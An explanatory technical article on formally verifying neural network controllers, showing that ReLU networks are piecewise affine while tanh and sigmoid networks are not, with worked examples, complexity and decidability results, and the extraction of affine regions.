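# Analysing ReLU controllers as piecewise-affine functions, and why tanh and sigmoid networks are excluded

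## Controllers, affine pieces and what is meant by projection

A neural network controller is a trained network that steers a physical system by taking measurements at regular intervals and computing what the motors, valves or switches should do next. Even a controller that works well in trials can be hard to prove anything about. Networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, are easier to reason about than most because they compute piecewise-affine functions, which means that the inputs divide into finitely many flat-sided regions and the network's output on each region is given by one formula of the form Ax + b.

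Control engineers call the system under control the plant. Its state, x, is a list of numbers describing its condition at one moment, such as the angle and angular speed of a pendulum. The controller computes a control input u from the state, the plant responds, and the new state goes back to the controller. Together, the plant and controller form the closed loop. Most safety questions are about the closed loop, since a controller that looks reasonable by itself can still drive a particular plant into an unsafe state. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider an authority that receives a finished controller from a vendor and has to decide whether to certify it. They look for an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. If that set contains no unsafe state, every trajectory that starts in it is safe.

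A plant with one state and one input is enough to show most of the ideas:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with x in [-2, 2].

Here x is the current state and x⁺ is the state one time step later. With no control (u = 0), the state grows by a fifth at every step. A state that starts at 2 would move to 2.4, outside the interval, so the controller has to counteract this growth.

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, s. The ReLU activation, max(0, s), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The tanh activation is a smooth S-shaped curve running from -1 to 1, and the sigmoid is the same curve rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last layer usually has no activation, so it outputs the weighted sums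 plus their constants.

Two small networks can control the plant above:

Controller A: u = -1 + ReLU(1 - 0.8x) - ReLU(-1 - 0.8x)

Controller B: u = -tanh(0.8x)

Controller A has two ReLU units, and its output is -0.8x clipped to [-1, 1]. Controller B has a single tanh unit, and its output has the same slope at zero but approaches the same two limits gradually. For both controllers, the question is whether every state that starts in [-2, 2] stays there and converges to zero.

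### Why sampled states cannot settle the question

The obvious thing to try is simulation. Suppose an engineer runs the closed loop with Controller A from 401 starting states, spaced 0.01 apart from -2 to 2, and every run behaves. Now add three more ReLU units to the controller, which contribute

1000·ReLU(x - 1.005) - 2000·ReLU(x - 1.007) + 1000·ReLU(x - 1.009).

This sum is zero except between 1.005 and 1.009, where it rises to a peak of 2. None of the 401 trajectories lands in that interval, so the simulation results are unchanged. But a state that starts at 1.007 now receives an input of about 1.19 instead of -0.81. The next state is about 2.40, so the modified controller fails in a way the test cannot detect.

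Weights of 1000 are contrived. A known limit on how steeply the controller can vary would rule out such a spike, and the samples would then give some information about the gaps between them. But that limit applies to the whole interval, so it needs its own proof. A finer grid only makes the gaps smaller, and the number of starting states quickly becomes very large. With six state variables, 401 values of each give about 4 × 10¹⁵ starting states.

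The same problem comes up when engineers train a second network to certify stability. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve* that such a network can satisfy the required conditions at every sampled point without satisfying them everywhere, so they verify it separately after training. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) treats verification as checking whether any input in the region violates the specification. A negative answer covers every point in the region, including those that were never tested.

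### Polytopes, linear programs and what counts as a proof

A linear inequality such as 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3 divides space in two along a flat boundary. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many such inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron. The interval [-2, 2] is a one-dimensional polytope, and a box is also a polytope. A function is affine if it has the form Ax + b, with a fixed matrix A and a fixed vector b. It is piecewise affine (PWA) if its domain splits into finitely many polyhedra and it is affine on each, possibly with a different A and b.

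These objects are useful because they let us analyse a controller with linear programs (LPs), which maximise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Solvers routinely handle LPs with thousands of variables, and they find the true maximum. So if a controller is affine on some polytope of states, one LP per output gives the largest value that output takes there, over infinitely many states, without sampling. A ReLU network always splits into such pieces, because each unit switches between two affine formulas. The tanh curve has no straight segment, so Controller B has no piece that an LP could treat exactly.

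Researchers call a verification method sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always ends with a correct yes or no. Usage varies a little. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists termination as a separate requirement, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound method to report only genuine counterexamples.

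A counterexample is a specific input that breaks the property. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple one for the function f(x) = x, where the input 0.99 refutes the claim that the output is at least 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1.

A sound method can easily be incomplete. Suppose a method uses only the fact that Controller A's output lies in [-1, 1] and ignores how the output depends on the state. From x in [-2, 2], it can conclude that the next state lies in [-3.4, 3.4]. This bound is correct but too loose to decide whether the state stays in [-2, 2], so the method should return "unknown".

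Verification researchers treat "unknown" as a far smaller fault than a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring in the annual contest for verification tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and loses 150 points for an incorrect result.

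### Control engineers already had piecewise-affine controllers

PWA controllers were in use well before anyone was verifying neural networks. They came out of model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, an MPC controller uses a model of the plant to predict its behaviour over the next several steps. It searches for the lowest-cost sequence of inputs that satisfies all the limits on states and inputs, applies only the first input, and then starts again from the newly measured state. This requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, which may be too slow for a cheap processor or a fast plant.

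Explicit MPC moves the optimisation offline. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, Bemporad (2000), in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, showed that the control law is a continuous piecewise-affine function of the state, so the engineer can compute it once and store it. At the optimum, some constraints are tight and the others have slack. Once the set of tight constraints is fixed, the optimality conditions become linear equations whose solution is an affine function of the state. The states for which that set is the right one satisfy a list of linear inequalities, so they form a polyhedron. There are finitely many such sets, and hence finitely many pieces.

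Controller A is an example. It comes from looking one step ahead on the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u and choosing u in [-1, 1] to minimise (x⁺)² + 0.5u². Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2(1.2x + u) + u = 0, so u = -0.8x. The cost is a parabola in u, so if that value falls outside the limits, the best choice is the nearer limit. Controller A is therefore -0.8x clipped to [-1, 1]. It has three pieces, one where u lies between the limits and one for each limit.

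Bemporad, Heemels and Lazar (2010) describe such a controller in *On the Synthesis of Piecewise Affine Control Laws* as essentially a lookup table of linear gains. Online, the processor finds which polyhedron contains the current state and applies the formula stored for it. They cite work that implemented explicit MPC on a custom chip with about 20,000 gates and achieved computation times of around a microsecond.

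The size of the table is a problem. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, note that even after engineers merge or discard regions, the number of regions still grows exponentially with the length of the look-ahead, the number of inputs and the number of constraints. This is a large part of why control engineers took an interest in ReLU networks, which also produce piecewise-affine functions but need only a modest set of weights. A theorem in *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) gives a size of deep ReLU network sufficient to represent any explicit MPC law exactly.

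In practice, engineers train a network on examples of what the MPC controller would do, and the network comes close to the original law but does not match it exactly. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn point out in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* that the learned controller loses the stability guarantee that the MPC design had. Someone then has to prove stability again for the trained network.

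### Four different things called projection

The term "projection" is common in this literature and can mean at least four different operations. The distinction matters because only some of them leave the controller unchanged.

People sometimes speak of projecting a ReLU network onto its piecewise-affine form when they only mean rewriting it. For example, Controller A can be written as a sum of two ReLUs or as a three-row table, and both describe the same function. The rewriting is exact, so anything proved about the table is true of the network. However, a network with many units may need a very long table.

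In geometry, projection means eliminating variables. A verifier usually describes a network by constraints on the state, the output, and the values before and after each hidden unit. Controller A has six such variables, namely x, u and two for each of its two ReLUs. The verifier's user needs only x and u. Projecting onto those two keeps every pair (x, u) for which some values of the hidden variables satisfy all the constraints. For each pattern of units on and off, the constraints define a polyhedron in the larger space, and Gokavarapu proves that the union of these polyhedra projects onto exactly the input-output pairs that the network produces. This requires constraints that describe the network exactly. If they are a relaxation, a simpler set that also admits some false behaviours, the projection can contain false pairs as well.

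Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, use "project" to mean a kind of fitting. They search a class of provably safe piecewise-linear policies (their word for controllers) for the one nearest to a partly neural policy. Their procedure splits a region of states in two with a randomly sampled plane, trains a safe linear policy on each side to imitate the original, and keeps the split if the overall match improves. The result is an approximation because the class may contain no policy that agrees with the network everywhere, and the search may miss the nearest one it does contain. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the step may be inexact and include a projection error in their analysis. A safety proof for the fitted policy does not apply to the original network until someone also proves a bound on the distance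 between the two. Controller B has no exact PWA form, so every piecewise-affine version of it is an approximation of this kind.

Output projection acts on the control input that the controller proposes. Li and You use the standard definition, in which the projection of a point onto a closed convex set is the nearest point in that set. When the allowed inputs form a box, projection clips each component to its limits. Schwan and colleagues show that clipping is itself a small ReLU network, which they write with one ReLU nested inside another. Controller A implements clipping with two ReLUs side by side. A ReLU network followed by clipping is therefore still piecewise affine, and its pieces can still be analysed exactly.

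Projection finds the nearest allowed input exactly, but the plant may then receive a different input from the one the network proposed, so the proof has to cover the network and the projection together. An allowed input also doesn't guarantee a safe state. For example, at x = 2 the input u = 1 is within its limits, but it sends the state to 3.4.

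## Which networks have finitely many affine pieces, and why tanh and sigmoid networks do not

A controller can be analysed piece by piece only if it is piecewise affine, so the first thing to check is which activation functions the network uses. This is normally quick to find in the model's code. A network whose hidden units are all ReLUs is piecewise affine, whatever its weights. A network of tanh or sigmoid units with the usual linear output layer is not affine on any region of its input space, however small, unless its output is constant. Both facts have short proofs, which also help with networks that mix activations.

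### Why every ReLU network is piecewise affine

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes each layer of a ReLU network as an affine map, after which ReLU is either applied to every entry or omitted. ReLU has two affine pieces on a single number and 2ᵐ on a list of m numbers, one for each combination of signs. Each combination is described by m linear inequalities. Every step of the network is therefore piecewise affine (PWA), and it remains to show that composing two PWA functions gives a PWA function.

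Suppose f(x) = Ax + b on a polyhedron P, and g(y) = Cy + d on a polyhedron Q, where Q is the set of y with Gy ≤ h. Take the points of P that f sends into Q. They satisfy the inequalities that define P, and also G(Ax + b) ≤ h, which rearranges to

GAx ≤ h - Gb.

Suppose f and g are piecewise affine, with f(x) = Ax + b on a polyhedral piece P and g(y) = Cy + d on a polyhedral piece Q. The points x in P with f(x) in Q are defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so they form a polyhedron. On that polyhedron, g(f(x)) equals the affine function CAx + (Cb + d). Every x lies in some P, and f(x) lies in some Q, so these polyhedra cover the input space. If f has p pieces and g has q, there are at most pq such polyhedra. Applying this argument layer by layer shows that a network with N ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ pieces.

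ReLU and affine functions are continuous, so the network is too. The formulas for neighbouring pieces therefore agree on their shared boundary, so it doesn't matter which piece a boundary point is assigned to.

Controller A has two units, so the bound allows four pieces, but it has only three. Its first unit is on when x < 1.25 and its second when x < -1.25, so the second is never on without the first.

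This proof uses only the fact that ReLU is piecewise affine, so it also applies to any other activation with finitely many affine pieces.

### Every continuous piecewise-affine function is some ReLU network

Arora and colleagues proved the converse in 2018, showing that for every continuous PWA function, some ReLU network computes it exactly. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) builds on this result. ReLU networks therefore compute exactly the class of continuous PWA functions, and no ReLU network of any size can exactly compute a function outside it. For example, a thermostat that jumps between full heating and none is piecewise affine but not continuous, so a ReLU network can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp.

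The proof reduces the problem to computing a maximum. Wang and Sun showed that every continuous PWA function of n variables is a finite sum, with plus and minus signs, of terms that each take the largest of n + 1 affine functions. For two numbers, max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a). Bollig gives a network for this with one hidden layer, which computes

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ - x₂) + ReLU(x₂) - ReLU(-x₂).

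The last two terms carry x₂ through the hidden layer unchanged. With more numbers, each hidden layer compares the remaining ones in pairs and keeps one from each pair, as in a knockout tournament. For n + 1 numbers, ⌈log₂(n+1)⌉ hidden layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a plant with six state variables (n = 6), three are enough.

Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured in 2021 that no shallower network would suffice in general. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* (2025) by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers. They also lowered the general bound to ⌈log₃(n-1)⌉ + 1 hidden layers. *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks* still reported in August 2026 that no continuous PWA function was known to need more than two hidden layers.

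*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers are enough to compute every continuous PWA function, in any number of variables. Two other groups found proofs at about the same time. Two is the minimum, because Mukherjee and Basu had already shown that one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

The proof represents the maximum of several linear functions as a polytope whose corners are their coefficient vectors. Adding two such functions corresponds to adding their polytopes point by point, and taking their maximum corresponds to taking the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains both polytopes. The maximum of n + 1 numbers corresponds to a simplex, the n-dimensional version of a triangle. A network with two hidden layers can compute the function corresponding to any pyramid whose base is a parallelepiped,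 a box with slanted sides. Brunck and colleagues assemble the simplex by adding and subtracting these pyramids, up to leftover shapes of lower dimension, which they handle by induction. They give two proofs and formalize one in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

These results don't make two-layer controllers a good idea. The more concrete proof builds the maximum of n numbers from a sum over n!·2ⁿ⁻² pyramids. A plant with six state variables needs the maximum of seven numbers, so the sum has 161,280 terms, not counting the leftover terms. The construction also divides by n!, and some division of this kind is unavoidable. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* that if all the weights are decimal fractions, computing the maximum of zero and n inputs takes at least ⌈log₃(n+1)⌉ hidden layers. Their general theorem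 gives the same bound for binary fractions, and so for floating-point weights. The bound first exceeds two at nine inputs. A network with floating-point weights may therefore still need more than two hidden layers to copy a PWA control law exactly.

### Why a tanh or sigmoid network has no affine piece

The second derivative of Controller B, -tanh(0.8x), is 1.28·tanh(0.8x)·(1 - tanh²(0.8x)), which is zero only at x = 0. The slope therefore changes throughout every interval, so no stretch of the curve is straight. The general proof also rules out flat patches in larger networks, where the curves of many units might otherwise cancel.

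The argument for excluding tanh and sigmoid networks relies on real-analyticity. A function is real-analytic if, around every point, it equals its Taylor series on some neighbourhood. The exponential function is real-analytic. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and Their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, write the sigmoid as eˣ/(eˣ + 1) and tanh as (e²ˣ - 1)/(e²ˣ + 1). The denominators are never zero, so both functions are real-analytic on the whole line. Sums and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so tanh and sigmoid networks, which are built entirely from them, are real-analytic too.

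Now suppose that one output N of such a network agrees with an affine function L on some open region. Pick a point p inside the region and any other point q, and follow the difference along the line through them:

g(t) = N(p + t(q - p)) - L(p + t(q - p)).

The function g is real-analytic in t and is zero for every t near 0. Suppose t* < 1 is the largest value such that g is zero on [0, t*]. By continuity, g and all its derivatives are zero at t*, so every coefficient of its Taylor series there is zero. Then g is also zero slightly beyond t*, a contradiction. So g is zero up to t = 1, which means N(q) = L(q). Since q was arbitrary, the network is affine everywhere.

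A network of this kind that is affine everywhere must be constant. With a linear output layer, N = c + w₁h₁ + ... + wₘhₘ, where each h is the output of a tanh or sigmoid unit and lies between -1 and 1. N therefore always stays within |w₁| + ... + |wₘ| of c. An affine function with nonzero slope is unbounded, so if N is affine everywhere, its slope must be zero. A tanh or sigmoid network whose output is not constant is therefore not affine on any open region.

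The word "open" excludes thin sets such as lines. The network tanh(x₁) - tanh(x₂) is exactly zero along the line x₁ = x₂, but a line has no area. A PWA description of a controller on a box of states must cover the box, and even an infinite list of lower-dimensional pieces cannot do that, because each piece has zero volume.

The argument does not apply to ReLU because ReLU has no Taylor series at zero. ReLU is zero for negative inputs and increases for positive ones, which no real-analytic function can do.

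#### What a skip connection changes

Some controllers have a skip connection, which passes the state straight to the output, giving N(x) = Kx + b(x). Here Kx is often a hand-designed linear controller, and b is a tanh network that corrects it. N is no longer bounded, but b is, so the boundedness argument still applies to b. If N were affine on some open region, it would be affine everywhere, and b(x) = N(x) - Kx would be both affine and bounded. Then b would have to be constant, so the network would only add a fixed offset to the linear controller.

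If a network has skip connections that go through several hidden layers, we can safely conclude only what the Taylor series shows, which is that the network is affine everywhere or nowhere. A midpoint test can tell the two cases apart. The value of an affine function at the midpoint of two states is the average of its values at those states. If a real-analytic network fails this test once, by more than rounding error, it isn't affine everywhere, so it is affine nowhere. Controller B outputs 0 at x = 0 and about -0.92 at x = 2. The average is about -0.46, but its output at x = 1 is about -0.66. These three samples are enough to show that Controller B is affine nowhere in the state space.

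### Sorting the common activations

| Activation | Formula | Piecewise affine? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, s) | Yes |
| Leaky ReLU | s for s ≥ 0, αs otherwise, with a small fixed α | Yes: ReLU(s) - α·ReLU(-s) |
| Hard tanh | s clipped to [-1, 1] | Yes: -1 + ReLU(s + 1) - ReLU(s - 1) |
| Maxout | the largest of several affine functions | Yes: repeated use of a + ReLU(b - a) |
| Tanh, sigmoid | ratios of exponentials | No |
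| Softplus | ln(1 + eˢ) | No |
| SiLU, also called Swish | s · sigmoid(s) | No |
| GELU | s times the normal cumulative distribution at s | No |
| ELU | s for s ≥ 0, eˢ - 1 otherwise | No: straight on one side only |
| NLReLU | ln(1 + ReLU(s)) | No: straight on one side only |
| Softmax attention | averages weighted by exponentials of products of inputs | No |

Softplus, SiLU and GELU are real-analytic but unbounded, so networks built from them are in the same position as tanh networks with skip connections and can be affine everywhere. For example, SiLU(s) - SiLU(-s) equals s exactly, because sigmoid(s) and sigmoid(-s) add up to 1. A trained network is very unlikely to have weights that combine in this way, and the midpoint test will show whether it does.

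Attention, the central operation in transformer models, is curved even without the exponential in its softmax, because it computes its weights from products of one part of the input with another. Replacing the softmax, which turns those products into weights that add up to 1, with a piecewise-affine function would therefore not make attention piecewise affine.

The Taylor series argument does not apply to networks that mix activations, even if they contain only one ReLU. The function tanh(ReLU(x)) is flat for negative x and curved for positive x, so it has an affine region, but no finite set of affine pieces covers the whole line. Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning have ReLU hidden layers followed by a final tanh that keeps the control input within limits. The part before the tanh is piecewise affine and an engineer can analyse it exactly, but the complete controller is not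 piecewise affine.

Input encodings and normalisation layers can also stop a controller from being piecewise affine. A pendulum controller often takes the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead of the angle itself. A ReLU network is then piecewise affine in those inputs but not in the state, which the safety question is about. Layer normalisation also breaks the property, because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. Batch normalisation preserves it after training, because its statistics are then fixed and the operation is affine.

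### What an exact answer costs for a ReLU network

An exact analysis of finitely many pieces is guaranteed to finish, but it may take a very long time. Researchers usually study whether a network with rational weights maps any input in a given polytope to an output in a polytope of bad outputs. Such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves safety.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated quickly into it. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases.

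To certify a "yes", Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, specifies which of its straight pieces each unit is on. Once those are fixed, every unit contributes only linear conditions, and checking whether some input satisfies them all is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. Using the bad input itself as the certificate would require showing that it can be written down briefly. Wurm's argument works for any piecewise-affine activation. Wurm states it for the reverse question, whether all allowed inputs give allowed outputs, which belongs to co-NP, the class of problems where every "no" has a quickly checkable certificate.

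The problem is also as hard as any in NP, as Katz and colleagues showed in 2017. A small construction makes this believable. Take a logic puzzle in which each of several true-or-false variables must be set so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", has at least one true part. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem. Give the network one input in [0, 1] for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each input include the term

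x - ReLU(2x - 1),

which equals x up to one half and 1 - x after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. For each clause add a term such as ReLU(1 - a - (1 - b) - c), which is zero exactly when the three parts add up to at least 1. No term is ever negative. The network's output can therefore reach zero if and only if the puzzle has a solution, and a verifier that always answered quickly would solve every such puzzle quickly.

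That network has one hidden layer and may need to be very wide. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete when no hidden layer has more than four units, provided the network can be deep.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a trained controller with a few dozen units is rarely the worst case. Exact verification of ReLU networks is always decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers every such question correctly after finitely many steps. One such algorithm goes through all 2ᴺ on/off combinations of the N units and solves a linear program for each.

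### Whether tanh verification is decidable

Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists for tanh and sigmoid networks. Exact verification of tanh networks has not been proved undecidable, although people sometimes say it has. The problem is related to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski asked in 1951.

Tarski found an algorithm that decides the truth of any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, the order relation, logical connectives and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether such an algorithm also exists when the statements may contain the exponential function. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU units if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

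One direction of this equivalence is easy to prove. Suppose an algorithm could decide statements with exponentials, as Tarski asked. Wherever a network applies the sigmoid to a number x to give y, we can write the condition (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and a similar condition works for tanh. The verification question then becomes a statement that the algorithm can decide. This argument does not use NLReLU, so a positive answer to Tarski's question would make tanh verification decidable.

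The other half has to turn a verifier for networks into an algorithm for statements with exponentials. Tarski's statements can contain products of two unknowns, but networks only multiply by fixed weights. Isac and colleagues get around this with logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. They build the logarithm by inverting activation functions. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse of the sigmoid gives ln(x) - ln(1 - x), and twice the inverse of tanh gives ln(1 + x) - ln(1 - x). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves ln(x) - ln(1 + x), and adding NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x) gives ln(x). For x of 1 or more, NLReLU(x - 1) = ln(x).

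So this half of the proof, as it stands, needs NLReLU, which hardly any controller uses. Isac and colleagues point this out and leave removing NLReLU to future work. Their theorem does not show that verifying networks with tanh alone is as hard as Tarski's problem, and tanh verification could be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is negative. For sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, they cite an earlier proof by Ivanov and colleagues that verification is decidable whatever the answer to Tarski's question.

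The mistaken claim may come from a related result, that statements about the real numbers are undecidable if they may contain the exponential, the sine and the constants π and log 2. The sine crosses zero at infinitely many evenly spaced points, so formulas that contain it can single out the whole numbers, whose arithmetic is undecidable. The exponential without the sine cannot single out the whole numbers, because any set of real numbers definable with it is a finite union of intervals, a theorem of Wilkie's that Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) recall in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*. For a tanh controller with one state variable, the states at which the output exceeds some limit therefore form finitely many intervals, even though the controller has no affine pieces. The mistaken claim may also come from the fact that running a network repeatedly for an unlimited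 number of steps leads to undecidable questions, even with ReLUs.

### Schanuel's conjecture and exact ties

Most mathematicians who work on Tarski's question connect it to Stephen Schanuel's conjecture about numbers and their exponentials. Take n numbers whose combinations with rational coefficients equal zero only when every coefficient is zero. According to the conjecture, the list of these n numbers and their n exponentials contains at least n numbers that are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients relates them. For example, applying the conjecture to 1 and e implies that no such equation relates e and eᵉ.

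This is relevant to verification because the largest output over the query set can exactly equal the limit. A computer can calculate a tanh network's output to any number of digits, so if the largest output differs from the limit, enough digits will eventually show whether it is above or below. If the two are equal, the digits agree forever and the calculation never ends. An algorithm for the exact problem therefore needs a way to recognise true equalities. Schanuel's conjecture would provide one by ruling out equalities that don't follow from the ordinary rules for exponentials.

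Macintyre and Wilkie turned this idea into a theorem in 1996. If the conjecture is true for real numbers, an algorithm can test whether a polynomial in several unknowns and their exponentials has a real zero, and Tarski's question then has a positive answer. Berarducci and Gallinaro reach the same conclusion differently, starting from axioms for the real numbers with the exponential. The main axioms are that the exponential is its own derivative and that every bounded set a formula can describe has a least upper bound. Assuming the conjecture for real numbers, they prove that for every statement, either the statement or its negation follows from the axioms. A computer could then decide any statement by listing all possible proofs until it found one for the statement or its negation.

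Anyone can run this search today, and any answer it gives is correct because the axioms are true. Only the guarantee that it always stops depends on Schanuel's conjecture. In verification terms, the method is sound, and it is also complete if the conjecture is true. It would be far too slow to use in practice, so it is only of theoretical interest.

Both problems still appear to be open. Berarducci and Gallinaro's paper, dated June 2026, treats decidability as conditional, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026), from September, calls it a conjecture. Kojelis and Lutz describe Schanuel's conjecture as unsolved in October. AI systems settled many old problems that autumn, so a status reported a few months ago may be out of date. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection of those results as of 7 October, does not list Tarski's problem in its logic section, and it does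 not cover number theory, where a proof of Schanuel's conjecture would belong. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that Tarski's question is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so a negative answer would also be informative.

### Allowing a small error changes the answer

Engineers rarely care whether a control input reaches a limit exactly or misses it by a billionth. When the question includes a tolerance, exact equality no longer matters, and the difference between ReLU and tanh networks mostly disappears.

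Bournez and colleagues make this precise with a tolerance δ and a set of target outputs, which for a safety question are the bad ones. The verifier must return "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within δ of a bad value, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ from all bad values. In between, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks with at most six units per layer and any activation that meets some mild conditions. The activation must be continuous and not a polynomial, and at some point it must have a continuous, nonzero derivative. The activation and a bound on its steepness over any bounded interval must also be quick to compute. Tanh, sigmoid, GELU, SiLU, ELU, softplus and ReLU all meet these conditions.

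The tolerance allows us to round a bad input that has infinitely many digits, and the steepness limit determines how many digits to keep so that the output barely changes. A computer can then evaluate the network at the rounded input with sufficient accuracy. The rounded input therefore serves as a certificate that the computer can check quickly, as membership in NP requires.

The two possible answers have different uses. A "no" is a real proof of safety, since the verifier could not have given it if any output came within δ of a bad value. A "yes" may be a false alarm. Suppose that inputs of 0.95 or more are bad for the actuator and that the states are those in [-2, 2]. Controller B's largest output there is tanh(1.6), about 0.922, so it misses the bad values by 0.028. With δ = 0.01 the verifier has to answer "no". With δ = 0.02 it may answer either way, and with δ = 0.03 it has to answer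 "yes" although nothing is wrong. The engineer can shrink δ and try again, and this will eventually work unless the controller touches the limit exactly. (Bournez and colleagues state the theorem for inputs and outputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so in practice the numbers need rescaling first.)

Tanh and sigmoid networks therefore cannot be divided exactly into finitely many affine pieces, but proofs about them are still possible. Larger smooth networks call for systematic methods that enclose each curve between simpler bounds, but for Controller B some calculus is enough. The plant's next state under Controller B is 1.2x - tanh(0.8x). The slope is never less than 0.4, so the next state increases with the current one, and its extreme values on [-2, 2] occur at the endpoints. The plant moves from x = 2 to about 1.48 and from x = -2 to about -1.48, so no trajectory that starts in [-2, 2]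 leaves that interval.

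## Extracting the affine pieces and listing the regions

Analysing a ReLU controller takes only matrix multiplication, whereas Controller B required some calculus. An engineer runs the network once at a chosen state and records which units are on and which are off. This pattern gives the exact formula at that state and the region where the formula holds. To cover a query set, the polytope of states that a question is about, the engineer repeats this for every region in it, so whether the method is practical depends on the number of regions.

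### The formula and the region at one state

Take a controller with two hidden layers, with weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and constants b₁, b₂, b₃. From a state x it computes

z₁ = W₁x + b₁, h₁ = ReLU(z₁)

z₂ = W₂h₁ + b₂, h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

u = W₃h₂ + b₃.

Run it at some state and record the activation pattern, which lists the units that are on (their entry in z₁ or z₂ is positive) and the units that are off. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and let D₂ be the same for the second layer. At this state ReLU(z₁) equals D₁z₁, because the 1s keep the positive entries and the 0s remove the rest. Substituting D₁ and D₂ for the two ReLU steps gives u = Ax + b, with

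A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

b = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

*In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka, 2020) gives the same formulas for any number of layers. Each extra layer adds one D and one W to the product for A, and one term to b.

The formula holds for every state with the same activation pattern, and each unit contributes one inequality to the description of those states. With the pattern fixed, the inputs to the units are

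z₁ = W₁x + b₁

z₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂.

Each entry must be at least 0 if its unit is on and at most 0 if its unit is off. These inequalities are all linear in x, so together they define a polyhedron. The second-layer inequalities contain D₁, so they apply only where the first-layer inequalities hold.

Strictly, a unit is on only when its input is positive. But a unit whose input is exactly zero outputs zero whether we call it on or off. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, therefore replace "greater than zero" with "at least zero", so that every region includes its own boundary.

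Controller A has one hidden layer, with W₁ = (-0.8, -0.8) as a column, b₁ = (1, -1), W₂ = (1, -1) as a row and b₂ = -1. At x = 0.5 its two units receive 0.6 and -1.4, so the first is on and the second is off. The formulas give A = -0.8 and b = 1 - 1 = 0, so u = -0.8x. The inequalities are 1 - 0.8x ≥ 0 and -1 - 0.8x ≤ 0, which put x between -1.25 and 1.25. The other patterns work the same way:

| First unit | Second unit | Inequalities | Region within [-2, 2] | Control law |
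|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x ≤ 1.25, x ≤ -1.25 | [-2, -1.25] | u = 1 |
| On | Off | x ≤ 1.25, x ≥ -1.25 | [-1.25, 1.25] | u = -0.8x |
| Off | Off | x ≥ 1.25, x ≥ -1.25 | [1.25, 2] | u = -1 |
| Off | On | x ≥ 1.25, x ≤ -1.25 | Empty | None |

The three rows with a control law are the lookup table that explicit MPC would have stored for this plant.

### Removing redundant inequalities

An inequality is redundant if the others already imply it, as x ≤ -1.25 implies x ≤ 1.25 in the top row of the table. A linear program can test whether an inequality aᵀx ≤ c is redundant by maximising aᵀx subject to the other inequalities. If the maximum is no more than c, the inequality is redundant. In the top row, the maximum of x subject to x ≤ -1.25 is -1.25, which is below 1.25, so x ≤ 1.25 can be removed.

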